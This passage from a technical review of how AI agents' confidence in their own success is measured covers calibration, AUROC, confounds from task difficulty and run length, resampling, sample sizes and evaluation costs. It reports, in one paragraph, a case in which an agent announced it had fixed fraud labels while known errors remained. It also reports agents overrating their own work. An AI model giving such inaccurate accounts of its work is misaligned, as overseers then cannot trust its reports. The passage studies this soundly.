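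Evaluators can avoid the problem by copying the conversation at a checkpoint and asking the copy the question, while the original continues without it. *AgentTime* does this with finished sessions to ask agents how long they worked. If an agent will have to state its confidence in real use, evaluators should ask during the run itself and measure the question's effect by comparing with a second set of runs without it.

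### Has calibration improved with capability?

The models in the two software experiments are several generations old. Evidence from 2026 suggests that newer models are often better calibrated but haven't become consistently better at predicting which of their attempts will fail.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison, testing 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 GAIA research tasks and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*, with five runs of each task. After every run, the agent saw its full history and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude, but AUROC on GAIA didn't improve and got worse for some of the newest models.

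On the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues report that AUROC generally rose too, but for most models, accepting only the most confident runs gave no better accuracy than accepting runs at random. All the agents were still severely overconfident. These results cover 26 tasks, because Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 that another audit had found faulty. Many agents looked worse calibrated on the full set, which includes the faulty labels.

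Rabanser and colleagues think better training may have reduced overconfidence. A simpler possibility is that success rates rose towards a fixed level of confidence, which would explain better calibration without better ranking. For example, if an agent reports 90% confidence after every run and its success rate rises from 50% to 85%, its calibration error falls from 40 points to 5, but its AUROC stays at 0.5. Opus 4.7 fits this explanation less well because it was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

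On single questions, at least, some newer models estimate their chances better than older ones, and changes in accuracy don't explain all of the improvement. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.191 and Opus 4.6 had 0.103. Always forecasting each model's average accuracy would have scored 0.220 and 0.182, so the advantage over a constant forecast grew from 0.029 to 0.079. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better than a constant forecast, while Gemini 3.1 Pro beat one by 0.040. But the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also a newer model, scored 0.367, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%.

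Agents from mid-2026 differ in whether they overrate or underrate their work. In *AgentTime*, coding agents rebuilt programs from scratch and estimated, from 0 to 100, how well they had done. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to work that earned less than 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points.

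Opus 5 averaged 96.8%, which left hardly any room to guess too high, so its reversal is less impressive than it looks. On one very hard program, it and Sol each guessed around 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%. The question also changed between the two pairs of models. The older pair had to print a score "estimated from your own sense of effort" before stopping, while the newer pair answered a separate question about how well they had done. These scores measure partial credit, so the errors can't be compared directly with those from SWE-bench Pro.

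Two other tests also found overconfidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered research questions using tools. Its stated confidence averaged 98.5% over 123 answers, of which 82.9% were correct. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. On two benchmarks, the forecasts of GLM-5.2, a large model, were 13 and 15 points too high, and those of the small Qwen3.5-9B were 38 and 41 points too high. Every model lowered its forecast on the harder benchmark, but by less than its success rate fell.

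An honest agent can still sincerely report a wrong estimate. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for that model, describes a considerable improvement in honesty, yet the model is one of the two that overrated their programs by 20 points. An agent can also leave out problems it knows about. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of judgement in software work, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 announced that it had fixed a set of fraud labels while known errors remained. This is a single case, and it can't be scored for calibration because the agent gave no probability.

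The household study by Yang and colleagues comes closest to repeating the before, during and after design on recent models. Before starting, the models generally predicted that they would complete nearly everything. Their judgements of the final outcome were more accurate afterwards than before, which again differs from the small gap Kaddour and colleagues found. But the models' confidence in those judgements also rose, and their ECE at the end still ranged from 0.09 to 0.35.

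## Separating real foresight from task difficulty and run length

A confidence score can rank successful runs above failed ones without using anything that happened in them. Suppose half of an airline agent's tasks are simple bookings, which it completes 90% of the time, and half are complex ones, which it completes 20% of the time. Suppose also that the score is 0.9 for every simple booking and 0.2 for every complex one. About 82% of the successes are then simple bookings, and 89% of the failures are complex ones. If we draw one success and one failure at random, the success has the higher score 73% of the time, and the two tie 25% of the time. With half credit for ties, the AUROC is about 0.85.

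Two attempts at the same booking always get the same score, so the AUROC within each task is 0.5. The airline could use this score to decide which bookings to give the agent, but not to detect mistakes during a booking, such as a search for the wrong Friday.

### Ranking tasks instead of attempts

Pooled AUROC compares every success with every failure. Let $w$ be the share of these pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task. Then

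$$A_{\text{pooled}}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{across}} .$$

Suppose the agent attempts 50 simple and 50 complex bookings ten times each, with 550 successes and 450 failures. These form 247,500 pairs of one success and one failure. Only 1,250 pairs come from the same booking, so $w$ is 0.5%. If a monitor learned to rank attempts at the same booking perfectly and nothing else changed, pooled AUROC would rise by 0.0025.

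*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* finds that $w$ is at most 0.07% in four collections of repeated agent runs. The largest collection has 80,036 coding runs by three Llama models. Scoring each run by how often the same model failed the same task in its other attempts gives a pooled AUROC of 0.945, although a task's failure rate can't separate two attempts at that task. The same approach gives AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.90 on *τ²-Bench*. Oh and colleagues got 0.47 to 0.69 on that benchmark using confidence scores, but they tested different models.

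When there is only one attempt at each task, $w$ is zero. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that a pooled AUROC, however high, then can't show that a score contains information about the attempt. The pilot by Oh and colleagues has this design, and so does the test by Kaddour and colleagues on 100 software tasks. If the models in that test mostly recognised hard tasks, that would explain why seeing the finished patch didn't improve their ranking.

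A comparison of attempts at the same task also has to hold the agent fixed, because the agent's identity can itself predict failure. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) compares several models' runs on the same software issues. Within an issue, the model's identity alone predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.72, while predictors based on the run reach only 0.60 to 0.61. Adding a predictor's score to the issue's difficulty and the model's identity left pooled AUROC essentially unchanged in all 18 configurations.

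Confidence in single answers behaves similarly. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four confidence measures based on token probabilities with five reasoning models. In all 20 combinations, the measure ranked questions by difficulty better than it ranked right and wrong answers to the same question. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also reports that predictors do much worse when they have to rank answers to the same question. However, in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe on internal activations did worse within questions than overall on every dataset but stayed well above chance.

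### Steps elapsed and final length

Run length can also be mistaken for foresight. An agent that hasn't solved its task tends to keep trying until the budget runs out, so failed runs are often long. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed coding runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark.

Many trajectory scores rise or fall with the number of steps. If an agent states 95% confidence at every step, the product of these values is 0.60 after 10 steps and 0.08 after 50. If successful runs take 10 steps and failed ones take 50, the product separates them perfectly, although the agent's stated confidence never changed.

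Failed runs can be longer or shorter than successful ones, depending on which runs are compared. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared 19 coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Task difficulty varies among one agent's runs, while runs on the same task come from agents of different ability. The rules for ending a run also affect the link between length and failure. Fan and colleagues found that failed runs were longer on all their task sets except BFCL, which ends a round as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool.

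A live monitor can count the steps a run has taken but not the steps that remain. Lin and colleagues measured how much a forecast improves when it also uses the run's final length. On HotpotQA, 77% of the runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached step six. A forecast based only on the current step number had an AUROC of 0.562, and adding the final length raised it to 0.645. On ALFWorld, failed runs usually continue to the 50-step limit, so final length is almost enough to predict whether a run succeeded. For Qwen3.5-9B, adding it lowered the Brier score from 0.168 to about 0.003.

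Recording scores at a fraction of the completed run also leaks its final length. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* rebuilt a published failure predictor and got an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% mark. The AUROC was 0.566 at a fixed turn, where the predictor saw about as much of each run. Predicting failure from final length alone gave 0.614.

### Four comparisons

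Hathidara uses four versions of AUROC to separate these explanations. All four label each step with the outcome of its run, but they differ in which pairs of steps they compare.

| Comparison | Pairs of steps | What can raise it above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful run with any step of a failed run | Task difficulty, step number, foresight about the attempt |
| Between tasks | The same pairs, with each confidence replaced by the mean for its task | Task difficulty |
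| Within task | Steps from successful and failed attempts at the same task | Step number, foresight about the attempt |
| Within task, same step | The same, but only steps with the same number | Foresight about the attempt |

The last two use only tasks with at least one success and one failure. Let $M$ be the set of these tasks and $A_s$ the AUROC for task $s$. Let $C$ be the set of combinations of task and step number that both a successful and a failed attempt reached, with AUROC $A_{s,t}$. Then

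$$A_{\text{within}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{s\in M}A_s, \qquad A_{\text{same step}}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(s,t)\in C}A_{s,t} .$$

The step number matters within a task. Suppose one attempt at a booking succeeds after 10 steps and another fails after 50. A score that falls by one at each step has a within-task AUROC of 0.90, because most steps of the failed attempt come later than any step of the successful one. The AUROC drops to 0.5 when we compare only steps with the same number.

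A high between-task value doesn't prove that the agent recognised hard tasks in advance, because after a few steps a task's mean confidence also reflects how the attempts have gone. Mean confidence at the first step, before the environment has responded, can reflect only the task and the agent's first action.

### An agent trained to forecast its own success

Hathidara used these comparisons to find out what an agent learns when training rewards accurate forecasts. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B stated at every step how likely the run was to succeed. The basic reward was 1 minus the squared error of that forecast.

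One experiment trained the agent on recorded runs from ALFWorld, TextWorld (a set of text adventures) and WebShop. It used one run per game, so only pooled AUROC was available.

| Environment | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step number and output length alone | Trained confidence, adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
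| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Training raised AUROC in all three environments, but a regression using only the step number and the length of the agent's output beat the trained confidence on ALFWorld and TextWorld. Training did add something beyond these two variables, since AUROC adjusted for them was only 0.479 to 0.534 before training. With one run per game, the improvement could come from knowing which games are hard. The WebShop figures are based on only 18 to 23 successes.

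Average token entropy was a useful signal even before training. It predicted success better than stated confidence in all three environments, with AUROCs of 0.741, 0.667 and 0.806.

In another experiment, the agent learned from its own live attempts at ALFWorld games, six per game in each round of training. Hathidara trained four versions with slightly different rewards and tested them on 128 new games.

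| Comparison | Untrained agent | Four trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all steps | 0.740 | 0.742 to 0.799 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Within task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
| Within task, same step, all steps | 0.633 | 0.607 to 0.685 |

All four versions had a statistically significant pooled gain over the first three steps, but none had a significant gain within tasks. Hathidara concludes that training taught the agent which games it would fail, but not which attempts at a given game would fail. The first-step forecasts support this, since their pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700 while their within-task AUROC stayed at chance.

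The evidence against a within-task gain is weak, because only 15 to 20 of the 128 games had both a success and a failure, and only 7 to 13 had mixed outcomes both before and after training. For the version with the best pooled AUROC, the 95% interval for the within-task change over the first three steps is −0.262 to +0.062, so a modest improvement is still possible. Even the between-task gain was significant for only one of the four versions.

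Over all steps, the step number alone again did better than stated confidence. On the untrained agent's runs, it had a pooled AUROC of 0.817 and a within-task AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.740 and 0.651 for stated confidence. Over the first three steps, the step number's pooled AUROC fell to 0.50, so it cannot explain the gain from training seen in those steps.

Most of the improvement in calibration, which looks much larger than the improvement in ranking, came from the agent learning to state low probabilities. ECE over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Only about 5% of steps belonged to successful runs, and a constant forecast equal to that share would also have had a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, depending on the agent. Over all steps, the trained forecasts were therefore about as good as a constant.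 Over the first three steps they were slightly better, with Brier scores of 0.137 to 0.157 compared with about 0.15 to 0.16 for a constant.

On TextWorld, within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.070 after training (95% interval 0.010 to 0.130) on the games that allowed a before-and-after comparison. This is weak evidence that the agent could foresee which attempts would succeed, because its average after training was still only 0.506, and a control agent rewarded in training only for stating its confidence in the right format reached 0.517. A live test on WebShop had two or three games with mixed outcomes, too few to measure anything within tasks.

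### Stated confidence against the step number

Lin and colleagues compared stated confidence with a forecast that uses only the current step number. They fitted this baseline on some runs and tested it on others.

| Agent and task | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number | Brier score, stated confidence | Brier score, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.251 | 0.228 |
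| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.300 | 0.168 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.595 | 0.089 |

On ALFWorld, the step number was clearly better than stated confidence on both measures. On HotpotQA, stated confidence ranked runs slightly better and the step number gave slightly better probabilities, but neither difference is significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence ranked its HotpotQA runs significantly better than the step number did. Most of those runs were short and similar in length, so the step number had an AUROC of only 0.495.

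The ALFWorld result reflects task difficulty as well as run length, because the step number is also evidence of how hard the task is. Qwen's runs on the easiest type of household task took 16.3 steps on average and succeeded 96.7% of the time, while those on the hardest type took 46.1 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. By step 30, most runs on the easiest type have finished, so a run still in progress is probably on a harder task.

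The step-index baseline gives every run at step 30 the same forecast, so it can't help choose which of them to stop. Its advantage on ALFWorld shows that the agents' stated confidence doesn't reflect how the chance of success falls as runs get longer. Only comparing runs at the same step would show whether that confidence helps distinguish unfinished runs that are likely to succeed from those likely to fail.

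Recalibration turned Llama's forecasts into a nearly constant 11%, which brought the ECE close to zero but added no foresight. The AUROC was 0.498, and the Brier score was 0.098, the same as for a constant forecast. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would have ranked the recalibrated forecasts above the step-index baseline, which had an ECE of 0.009 but was more informative.

### Matching, residualising and stratifying

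The cleanest remedy is *matching*, which compares successful and failed attempts by the same agent at the same task. It needs repeated runs and discards every task on which the agent always succeeded or always failed. In the three largest collections in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, 22% to 28% of model-task pairs had both outcomes. The results therefore describe tasks that the agent sometimes solves, and may not apply to those it nearly always solves or fails.

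Matching doesn't always remove the signal. In the Llama coding runs, a predictor trained on features such as error messages and repeated actions had a within-task AUROC of 0.517 after two turns, 0.599 after ten and 0.653 after twenty. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, it still rose from 0.509 to 0.598 between turns 1 and 10, so the loss of short runs doesn't explain the increase. For a stronger coding model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, similar predictors stayed at about 0.50 throughout the first twenty turns. Across 17 models in another collection, within-task AUROC tended to be lower for more capable agents, but the models also differ in other ways, so greater ability may not be the cause.

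*Residualising* subtracts the part of a score that a regression can predict from the step number, the output length or some other nuisance variable. The last column of Hathidara's WebShop, ALFWorld and TextWorld results comes from this method. It works with one run per task, but it removes only relationships that the regression can represent. It can also remove genuine warnings, because extra steps are sometimes a symptom of failure, as when an agent goes in circles after misunderstanding the request.

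*Stratifying* groups similar tasks and calculates AUROC inside each group. It needs no repeated runs, but difficulty still varies within a group. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks labelled "easy" and 60% of the time on the other half, a score that only separates the easier half from the harder half still has an AUROC of 0.70. Narrower groups reduce this problem but leave fewer successes and failures in each.

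### Estimating difficulty without repeated runs

If an evaluator has only one attempt per task, *It's the Problem, Not the Path* recommends testing whether a confidence score adds anything to an explicit estimate of difficulty. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams, can provide one. In its simplest form, agent $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$, and

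$$\Pr(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}} .$$

The airline agent's success rates of 90% and 20% correspond to $\theta-\beta$ values of 2.20 and −1.39, so the complex bookings are 3.58 units harder. Estimating difficulties this way normally requires results from several agents on the same tasks.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict the difficulty of new coding tasks from their descriptions, code, tests and reference solutions. On held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks, the resulting forecasts had an AUROC of 0.841 without using any runs of those tasks, compared with 0.718 for a forecast that used only each agent's average success rate. When the description was the only information about the task, the AUROC was 0.786, which matters because a user with a new task usually has no reference solution.

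The difficulty estimates are less reliable on unfamiliar benchmarks. When Ge and colleagues fitted their model on three benchmarks and tested it on a fourth, the best AUROC was 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, a test of making software run faster. If the difficulty estimate is poor, a confidence score could appear to add information about the run when it only corrects that estimate. The simple formula also assumes that all agents find the same tasks hard. If one agent is unusually good at database problems, some of the information its confidence adds may only reflect that skill.

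Even when a monitor reads the whole run, it can add little to a prediction based on task difficulty. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* used 6,727 runs by 17 models and first predicted each outcome from the same model's other attempts at the task. This gave an AUROC of 0.894 and a Brier score of 0.103. Adding information from the complete run raised AUROC to 0.923 but left the Brier score at 0.103. The run alone gave an AUROC of 0.726 and a Brier score of 0.211.

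### Why difficulty is still worth knowing

A forecast that is right because the task is easy can still be useful. The score in the airline example is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.125, about half that of a constant 55% forecast. A customer with a complex booking benefits from knowing that the agent has a 20% chance of success, even if the estimate is the same before every attempt. Zhou and colleagues used this kind of information to save computation, generating fewer answers to questions on which a model seemed certain early on and giving more weight to answers with high certainty near the end. Their method averaged 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a vote among 256 answers per question, and generated about 18% as many tokens.

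Even the best possible forecaster can have a within-task AUROC of 0.5 early in a run. All attempts at a booking, for example, begin with the same request. If success depends on how a simulated customer phrases a later reply, no forecaster can rank the attempts better than chance at step 1.

An airline deciding whether to give a booking to an agent or a person can use a score that only identifies hard tasks. But if the agent is halfway through and the airline is considering restarting it, the booking is equally hard either way, so the score has to reflect how the current attempt is going.

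## How many runs are needed and what they cost

Comparing attempts at the same task takes repeated runs, and every run costs money, so evaluators need to estimate in advance how many to make. They will underestimate that number if they count each forecast as a separate result, because all the forecasts in a run share one outcome. Suppose an agent makes 200 runs, with a forecast at each of ten checkpoints, and half the runs succeed. Treating the 2,000 forecasts as independent results gives the success rate a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, but the correct figure, based on 200 outcomes, is 3.5 points.

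Extra checkpoints add some information if the agent's forecast changes during the run. Let $m$ be the number of checkpoints per run and $r$ the correlation between the errors (forecast minus outcome) at any two of them. The variance of the average error is $1+(m-1)r$ times as large as it would be for independent forecasts. With ten checkpoints and a correlation of 0.8, this factor is 8.2, so the 2,000 forecasts estimate the average error about as precisely as 244 independent ones would.

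### Resampling whole runs

Evaluators can get an interval for any of these measures from the *bootstrap*. They draw 200 runs at random from the 200 they have, allowing repeats, and keep every checkpoint of each run they draw. They recalculate the measure, repeat the procedure a few thousand times, and use the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the agent attempted each task several times, they have to draw tasks instead of runs and keep all the attempts at each one, because attempts at the same task are equally hard.

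Drawing individual forecasts instead of whole runs makes the interval too narrow. The error is small on short runs and grows as runs get longer. On HotpotQA, where runs averaged 3.2 steps, Lin and colleagues got an interval of ±0.032 by drawing runs and ±0.027 by drawing forecasts.

An interval also accounts for only one comparison. Hathidara reports about 100 before-and-after differences, so if training had no effect and the comparisons were independent, about five of the 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance. In the HotpotQA test, five of twelve differences had intervals that excluded zero, but only two remained significant after Lin and colleagues corrected for the twelve comparisons.

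### Refitting in every resample

Some forecasts, such as a recalibrated confidence or the step-number baseline, depend on a curve that the evaluator fits to one half of the runs and applies to the other. An ordinary bootstrap resamples the resulting predictions without refitting the curve, so it ignores how much the curve would change with a different set of runs. Lin and colleagues therefore refit the curves in every resample. They also keep all copies of a run on the same side of the split, so that no curve is tested on a run it was fitted to.

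| Forecast on HotpotQA | TC-ECE | 95% interval without refitting | 95% interval with refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.125 | 0.102 to 0.165 | 0.102 to 0.165 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.018 to 0.076 | 0.017 to 0.133 |
| Step number | 0.046 | 0.038 to 0.083 | 0.025 to 0.127 |

Refitting roughly doubled the width of the intervals for the two fitted forecasts. Without refitting, the step number seemed better calibrated than stated confidence, and neither ranked runs detectably better. With refitting, the calibration difference was no longer significant (−0.001 to +0.127), and stated confidence ranked runs slightly better, though this was one of the three differences that weren't significant after the correction.

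To compare two methods, evaluators should calculate the difference between them within each resample. Checking whether their intervals overlap wastes information, because it ignores the fact that both methods are tested on the same easy and hard runs. Refitted intervals may be slightly too wide, since each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct runs, which leaves less data for fitting the curve.

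### How precise an AUROC is

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for the standard error of AUROC in 1982, for use in radiology. With $n_1$ successes, $n_0$ failures and an AUROC of $A$,

$$\mathrm{SE}(A)=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}},\qquad Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\quad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

Here $Q_1$ is the chance that two random successes both score higher than one random failure, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random success scores higher than two random failures. The expressions for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are approximations that assume the scores follow a particular distribution. The formula also assumes that each run has one score and that the runs are independent.

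With 35 successes, 65 failures and an AUROC of 0.65, the numerator is $0.23+2.01+5.74=7.97$ and the denominator is 2,275, so the standard error is 0.059 and the 95% interval runs from 0.53 to 0.77. This range is wide enough to include both a nearly useless score and one that would be good by the standards of agent research. These counts match a real test by Kaddour and colleagues, in which GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35 of 100 software tasks. For its AUROC of 0.62, the formula gives an interval of 0.50 to 0.74, close to the 0.50 to 0.75 they reported.

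The precision of an AUROC estimate depends largely on the number of runs with the rarer outcome. At an AUROC of 0.65, 1,000 runs with 50 failures give the same standard error, 0.036, as 234 runs split evenly between success and failure. Kimi-K2.5 had 110 successes and four failures on telecom tasks, so the AUROC of 0.645 has a standard error of 0.13 and a confidence interval of 0.40 to 0.89.

The formula can also show when a published interval is too narrow. Hathidara reports an AUROC of 0.864 for one agent trained on recorded WebShop runs, with an interval of 0.822 to 0.903 computed by resampling steps. Hathidara acknowledges that such intervals understate the uncertainty. If the test data contained about 20 successful runs, as in the main WebShop comparison, treating each run as one observation gives an interval at least as wide as 0.76 to 0.97, regardless of the number of failed runs.

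Comparing two methods takes far more runs than showing that one of them works. With 35% successes, about 125 runs give an 80% chance of showing that an AUROC of 0.65 is better than chance, at the usual 5% significance level. Telling 0.65 from 0.70 takes about 1,060 runs if both methods score the same runs and their estimates have a correlation of 0.5. If each method scores a separate set of runs, the comparison takes about 2,100 runs per method.

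### Why small samples inflate ECE

ECE is biased upward because it counts chance misses in either direction, and the bias shrinks as the number of runs in each bin grows. In a bin of $n$ runs with true success rate $p$, the observed success rate differs from $p$ by about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/(\pi n)}$ on average. With ten equally full bins spread evenly from 0 to 1, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected ECE close to $1/\sqrt N$ on $N$ runs. This is about 0.10 for 100 runs, 0.07 for 200 and 0.03 for 1,000.

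More checkpoints don't help if the agent repeats the same confidence throughout the run, because all ten copies fall in one bin with the same outcome. The bootstrap doesn't remove the bias either. Resampling adds more chance error to what the sample already has, and Lin and colleagues note that their intervals don't correct for it.

A *debiased* estimator subtracts the part of the error that chance would be expected to produce. This is easiest with squared gaps. If a bin has mean forecast $\bar c$ and observed success rate $\bar y$, then

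$$\mathbb E\big[(\bar y-\bar c)^2\big]=(p-\bar c)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

Only the first term is calibration error. The quantity $\bar y(1-\bar y)/(n-1)$ is an unbiased estimate of the second, so the corrected total is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\left[(\bar y_m-\bar c_m)^2-\frac{\bar y_m(1-\bar y_m)}{n_m-1}\right].$$

Ananya Kumar, Percy Liang and Tengyu Ma proposed this correction for machine learning in 2019. Suppose an agent forecasts a 60% chance of success on each of ten runs and five succeed. The squared gap between the forecast and the success rate is 0.01. Subtracting the correction of 0.028 gives an estimate of −0.018, which is no evidence of miscalibration. If 500 of 1,000 runs succeed, the correction is only 0.00025, so almost all of the squared gap reflects miscalibration.

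The correction assumes that the runs in a bin are independent, so evaluators should apply it to one checkpoint at a time. If they pool checkpoints, they can instead compare the result with that of a simulated calibrated forecaster, as Lin and colleagues did. The Brier score doesn't need the correction, because its sample average is an unbiased estimate of its true value as long as the forecaster wasn't fitted to the same runs.

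### Late steps

Fewer runs reach the later steps, so overconfidence there is harder to measure. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of ending the run in failure. Of 200 runs, about 72 get past step 20 without failing, and about 15 get past step 50. If about half of the runs remaining at each point succeed, the standard error of their success rate is 3.5 percentage points at the start, 5.9 after step 20 and 13 after step 50. An evaluation would need to start with about 1,300 runs to have 100 left after step 50.

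Runs drop out faster on some tasks than on others. On ALFWorld, 68% of the Qwen runs and 75% of the Llama runs reached step 20. On HotpotQA, only 15 of 300 runs reached step 6. Evaluators can combine forecasts from neighbouring late steps, such as 41 to 50, but most of these forecasts come from the same few runs, so combining them adds little independent data.

### More tasks or more attempts

With a budget of 400 runs, an evaluator could run 400 tasks once each or 100 tasks four times each. The choice depends on how much the outcomes vary between tasks and between attempts at one task. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the tasks' success probabilities and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance of the outcome within a task. For $K$ tasks with $r$ attempts each, the standard error of the success rate is

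$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Kr}} .$$

If the variance is 0.10 between tasks and 0.15 within them, running 400 tasks once each gives a standard error of 0.025. Running 100 tasks four times each gives 0.037, the same as running 182 tasks once each.

However, single attempts don't allow comparisons within a task. Two attempts at the same task have different outcomes with probability $2\times0.15=0.3$, and four attempts form six pairs, so the 100 repeated tasks give about 180 pairs with one success and one failure. One compromise is to run 200 tasks once and another 50 tasks four times. If the evaluator weights the two groups by their precision, the standard error is 0.029 and there are about 90 such pairs.

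Repeats become cheaper in comparison when each task takes work to prepare, for instance to write a checker. If preparing a task costs $C_{\text{task}}$ and a run costs $C_{\text{run}}$, the number of attempts that gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{task}}}{C_{\text{run}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}} .$$

Given the variances above, if preparing a task costs as much as six runs, three attempts per task is best. If the tasks already exist, one attempt at each is best for estimating the success rate.

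Coding agents' success rates vary a lot between attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models with two harnesses and two randomness settings. Each of the twelve configurations made ten passes through the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in all. Within each configuration, the highest and lowest success rates over the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation between passes was 0.7 to 1.8 points. The example's within-task variance of 0.15 would give a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.15/500}$, or 1.7 points.

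Repeated runs are still needed when random sampling is turned off. At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most probable token, but rounding and the way servers batch requests still led to a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 points. In one case, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens. The first then continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check", which led to different searches, and only the second run solved the task.

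Within-task comparisons need mixed tasks, which the agent solves in some attempts and fails in others. In the same experiment, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym harness solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times, so about 37% of tasks were mixed. For the stronger Devstral-2 with a simpler harness, the share was 27%. An evaluator who wants 50 mixed tasks from agents like these therefore needs about 135 to 185 tasks with five attempts each, or 670 to 930 runs.

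Twenty mixed tasks are enough for a rough estimate. Hathidara's untrained agent had 20 mixed tasks among 128 ALFWorld games, and its within-task AUROC over the first three steps was 0.606, with an interval of 0.515 to 0.696. Halving the width of that interval would take about 80 mixed tasks, or about 500 games at the same rate.

Using many more repeats limits how widely the results apply. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used 52 runs per pairing of model and harness on a single task. That can measure variation on that task precisely, but it can't show how well a confidence score works on other tasks. Three runs per task, as in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), are enough to reveal large swings in score. On an expense claim task, one Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third.

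### What a run costs

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest public accounting of costs, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports median costs per task, calculated from the same leaderboard. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has newer figures, from June 2026, for three commercial models on another public leaderboard, the OpenHands Index. At the expensive end, a full evaluation on PaperBench, where an agent replicates 20 research papers, costs about $9,500, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

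| Tasks | Agent | Cost per run | Cost of 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline | Leaderboard median | $0.44 | $88 |
| GAIA | Leaderboard median | $0.85 | $170 |
| GAIA | GPT-5.5 | $0.74 | $148 |
| GAIA | Claude 5 | $7.91 | $1,580 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Leaderboard median | $3.26 | $652 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.5 | $1.52 | $304 |
| Commit0 (writing a software library) | Claude 5 | $12.48 | $2,500 |
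| PaperBench | o1 | $475 | $95,000 |

Most of these figures cover only model fees, but the PaperBench figure also includes computing and grading. The cost depends heavily on the agent, and one recent model costs ten times as much as another on the same GAIA tasks. On Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, two agents each solve 56.0% of the airline tasks, but one costs $42.11 and the other $11.36. A researcher comparing ways to measure confidence could run the cheaper agent almost four times as often for the same money, although the results might not carry over to other agents.

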